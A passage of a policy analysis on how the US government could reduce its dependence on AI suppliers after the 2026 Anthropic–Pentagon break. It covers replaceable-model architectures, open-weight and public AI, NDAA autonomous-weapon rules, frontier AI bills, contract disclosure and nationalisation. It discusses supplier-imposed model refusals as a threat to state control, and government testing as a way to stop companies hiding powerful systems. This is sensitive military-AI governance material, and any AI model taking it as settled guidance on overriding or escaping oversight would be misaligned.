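A government that owns its data can take it to another supplier, which also weakens the second step. But owning the data did not end the military's dependence on Palantir, because the company owned the code that connected the data and put it to use. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), both versions of the defence bill would make "government purpose rights" the default in Pentagon contracts. These rights generally let the government use what a contractor delivers,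 and share it with other contractors, for official work. If the government had held these rights to the code Palantir wrote for Maven, a competitor could have started from that code.

The Senate's version of these rights is narrower, and Field notes that it does not address how they would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. That is a serious gap for AI, since Claude reached Maven through Palantir. Suppliers may also charge more for giving up control of their code, or keep their best software out of the deal. Both bills contain related "right to repair" provisions, which would make it easier for the armed forces to fix their own equipment. But Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, doubts that the final text will include major reforms of this kind (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*).

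Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, want armed forces to design their systems so that they can replace any model. They define *decision sovereignty* as the state's control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how the system divides tasks among models, when models change, what the system refuses to do, what records it keeps, and who gives final approval. In their design, a request goes through roughly these stages:

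1. The system labels incoming data with its source and reliability.
2. One or more commercial models analyse the data and return summaries or options in a common format.
3. Software that the state owns checks the results against the state's rules, and turns to another model if the first is unavailable.
4. People review the recommendation, and only an authorised official can turn it into an action.
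5. The system records which model and version it used and what people changed, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision.

If every model has to return its results in the common format, one model can be replaced without changing the rest of the system. Claude was hard to remove from Maven partly because people had written prompts and workflows around that particular model. Wei and Shu also want a fallback mode for when no suitable model is available. Before buying, officials would ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

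The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu report no test of it. They may also have an interest in its adoption, because it is a public outline of their own design, the "Energetic Paradigm", whose inner workings they keep as trade secrets. Somebody would also have to write and maintain the state's layer of software. If a contractor does it, the military will depend on that contractor much as it now depends on Palantir.

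Wei and Shu treat refusals that a supplier builds into a model as a threat to the state's control. Their design would therefore weaken the third step of the argument by moving power from companies to the executive. Its records and compulsory reviews could also restrain officials, but only if someone outside the chain of command could read the records.

### Open-weight models

If a government runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the developer cannot withdraw it and so has little to bargain with, which weakens the third step. However, the government has to pay for the computing and the engineers itself and accept a somewhat weaker model. The Pentagon would also have few non-Chinese open-weight models to choose from.

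Some advocates of open weights would profit from them. Nvidia backs Reflection, one of the American companies developing such models, and can sell processors to anyone who wants to run them. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, so their warnings about open weights deserve the same caution. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong. Sitaraman and Pascal do not discuss the security merits of open and closed models in their paper.

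Open weights are most useful to governments that fear being cut off by Washington. They are much less reassuring to Americans who fear their own government, because a president could use an open-weight model to analyse citizens' data and no supplier could refuse or notice.

### Public AI and government expertise

The government could also build some of its own AI. Sitaraman and Pascal describe four layers of AI: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and the applications people use. They want public data centres, models trained there for public purposes, and many more government technical staff. Private developers would continue to operate. A public alternative would weaken the second and third steps even if the government rarely used it, because a supplier that asked for too much would know that officials could do the work themselves.

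The programmes that existed at the time fell well short of this. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers access to computing, relied on AI companies to contribute some of it. A contractor had developed the Pentagon's own platform for building AI models, which ran on a private cloud. The Department of Energy had asked for $455 million for a programme using its supercomputers. That is about a thousandth of the $450 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to cloud agreements it cannot cancel, though those agreements run for years.

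At that scale, the government could not match the leading models. The AI Arsenal request would fund far more computing power, but training a competitive model would also require researchers whom the companies pay extremely well. A public model is more realistic for specialised work that does not need the strongest AI.

Toh and Mullins propose a plan closer to what the government could afford. They would begin with the systems that organise military data and turn it into intelligence, where Palantir is hardest to replace. The Pentagon would still buy commercial technology. They accept that rebuilding expertise would be inefficient and expensive at first. The benefit would take years to appear, so an official with a short planning horizon has little reason to start.

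Hiring AI experts is probably worthwhile even if the government never builds a model. Officials who understand the technology can better judge a supplier's prices and claims. In-house engineers would also increase the number of people who might object to an abuse. But they would work for the executive, and a president who wanted obedience could try to replace them.

### Military AI rules in the defence bill

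Laws on how the military uses AI address the fifth step, the harm to democracy and freedom, whether or not the government depends on any AI company. The most advanced proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished in June.

A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but has never clearly defined them. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee's bill would put the phrase into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's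 budget by two-thirds. The bill would also forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets.

Putting these rules into law would stop the Pentagon from relaxing them by its own directive, as it can now. But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A weapon that chose its own targets could probably comply with the rules if a commander could supervise it and switch it off. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's amendment as keeping human authority over lethal force, but the amendment would not rule out such a weapon either.

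The protections against domestic surveillance are weaker. The Arms Control Association reports that they are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. The evidence supports stronger protections, because government misuse is best documented in surveillance.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December. The House approved its version in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed that month, and staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise (Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)). On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a funding package that might include it. He said the text could appear that weekend (Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026)). The main obstacle was a Democratic demand to cut off money for the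 war with Iran.

Both versions of the defence policy bill contain some system for reporting AI failures, so a compromise bill is more likely to include one. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes the House programme as covering incidents and vulnerabilities from development to deployment. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the final bill to hold the Pentagon to its legal and ethical obligations.

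If Congress does not finish by 3 January, both versions expire and the new Democratic majority starts again. Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, wrote much of the human-judgment framework with Senator Chris Coons, so it would probably return. The surveillance protections might not get stronger, since the less specific text is also based on their bill.

### Federal AI bills and contract disclosure

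The leading bills on frontier AI would address the fourth step by making it harder for companies to escape oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
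| Main requirement | models must meet government safety standards | developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests models | government staff inside the companies | independent organisations | independent organisations |
| Position in early December | discussion draft with one Republican backer | introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | revised without its original Republican co-author |

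The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the extreme case. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, making it harder for the company's leaders to keep a powerful system secret. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, when the companies' research may be far more automated.

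All three bills would increase the executive's power over the companies. The Commerce Department already used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. The ability to block a release would give an administration another way to punish a developer it disliked. Independent testers and clear safety standards would make such abuse easier to challenge in court. The bills also regulate developers more than their customers, so they would do little to stop an agency from misusing a model that had passed every test.

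The prospects for legislation are uncertain. The companies' September promise to regulate themselves is voluntary, and President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back an industry he sees as vital to competition with China and to the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end debate, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings where both parties are interested, but predicts that divided government will limit what passes.

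Disclosing contracts would cost less than any of these measures and would give Congress and the public more power. The Pentagon could publish a contract's type and price, the uses it permits and who settles disputes, without revealing what soldiers do with the model. Lawmakers could then see which limits depend on a supplier's goodwill and decide whether to put them into law, though disclosure would not prevent misuse.

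Congress can start with oversight, which needs no new statute. Democrats have promised to closely oversee the Pentagon's contracts and investments from the administration's first two years, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has named contracts with private companies as one of his topics. Committees can demand documents and question executives under oath. The White House seems to be preparing for this. A November newsletter, Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, reports that a new executive order requires companies with federal contracts to tell the White House if lawmakers question them about their work. This requirement does not forbid them to answer, but companies that saw what happened to Anthropic may answer more cautiously.

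### What would have changed the 2026 dispute

The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a test case for comparing these measures, because each would probably have had a different effect if it had been in force before 2026.

| Measure | Likely effect on the dispute | Who would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| A second frontier model on classified networks | the Pentagon rejects Anthropic's limits sooner and needs a shorter phase-out | the Pentagon |
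| A replaceable design for Maven | much less rebuilding when Claude leaves | the Pentagon |
| An open-weight or public model in reserve | routine work continues during the change | the Pentagon |
| The Senate committee's human-judgment rules | less to argue about on autonomous weapons, but no agreement on Anthropic's limit | Congress |
| A warrant requirement for analysing purchased data on Americans | most of the known disagreement over surveillance disappears | citizens |
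| Published contract terms | Congress learns of the restrictions while the Pentagon still accepts them | Congress and the public |

Ownership of the data would have changed little, because the government already owned the data it had put into Maven. The technical measures would have made the break quicker and easier for the Pentagon, but Anthropic would still have lost its place.

A surveillance law might have prevented the break. In the invented numbers used earlier, Claude with Anthropic's limits was worth 100 to the Pentagon and a competitor without limits was worth 105. Suppose that 6 of the competitor's 105 came from analysing purchased data about Americans. If the law had forbidden that for everyone, the competitor would have been worth

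105 − 6 = 99,

and the Pentagon would have done better to keep Claude on Anthropic's terms. "Any lawful use" would no longer have included the use that Anthropic refused. The result depends on the numbers, and it assumes that officials cared about what they could do with the model. If Hegseth mainly wanted to establish that no supplier sets conditions, he might have broken with Anthropic anyway.

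None of the measures in the table would have stopped the government from punishing Anthropic for refusing. Congress could reduce that danger by amending the designation law so that "manipulate" covers only hostile acts, which is how Judge Henderson read the word. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a supplier it did not trust, but would find it harder to keep that supplier out of other contractors' military work.

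### Public ownership

The most drastic remedy is for the state to nationalise the leading AI developers. This goes much further than the public AI that Sitaraman and Pascal want, which would compete with private companies, or the Pentagon's small shareholdings, which Congress is already considering limiting. Nationalisation would break the third and fourth steps almost completely, because a government-owned developer has no private owners who could use its military importance to enrich themselves.

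The case for government control gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. If a few companies build systems that could overturn a military balance or run much of an economy, voters should have more control over those systems than private shareholders do. Altman conceded some of this when he said it might be better if general AI "were a government project". Congress set a precedent after the Second World War, when it put atomic energy under government control and gave it to a civilian commission rather than the armed forces.

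The price would be enormous. OpenAI's proposed 5 percent stake was worth about $42.6 billion, which implies a value of roughly

$42.6 billion ÷ 0.05 = $852 billion

for the whole company. Investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. Buying both would therefore cost more than the $1.5 trillion that the administration requested for the Pentagon in 2027, and the government would also take on their computing contracts. It could not easily avoid paying, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A president would probably need Congress as well. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

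The more serious objection is that nationalisation would concentrate military, economic and informational power in one executive. A president who already commands the armed forces would also control companies that may come to do much of the economy's work, and the models that hundreds of millions of people use to get information. The government now has to impose its "unbiased AI" clauses through contracts, and a supplier can refuse to sell to it, but as owner it could order changes to a model directly. Merging the developers would also end the competition between them.

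Sitaraman and Pascal argue that publicly built AI would be more accountable, because Congress, the courts and the press could oversee it. That may be true of a model that helps to process veterans' benefits, but it is much less convincing for national security systems, where officials classify the contracts and can waive the safeguards. A public developer would need at least an independent board, open budgets and staff whom the president could not easily dismiss. But the present administration has removed members of the independent board that reviews surveillance programmes.

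Nationalisation would have prevented the dispute of 2026 in the sense that Anthropic could not have refused the Pentagon. Its managers would have been officials working for the president. They could have objected privately or resigned, but they could not have sued the Pentagon over a contract, and the public might never have learned what they objected to.
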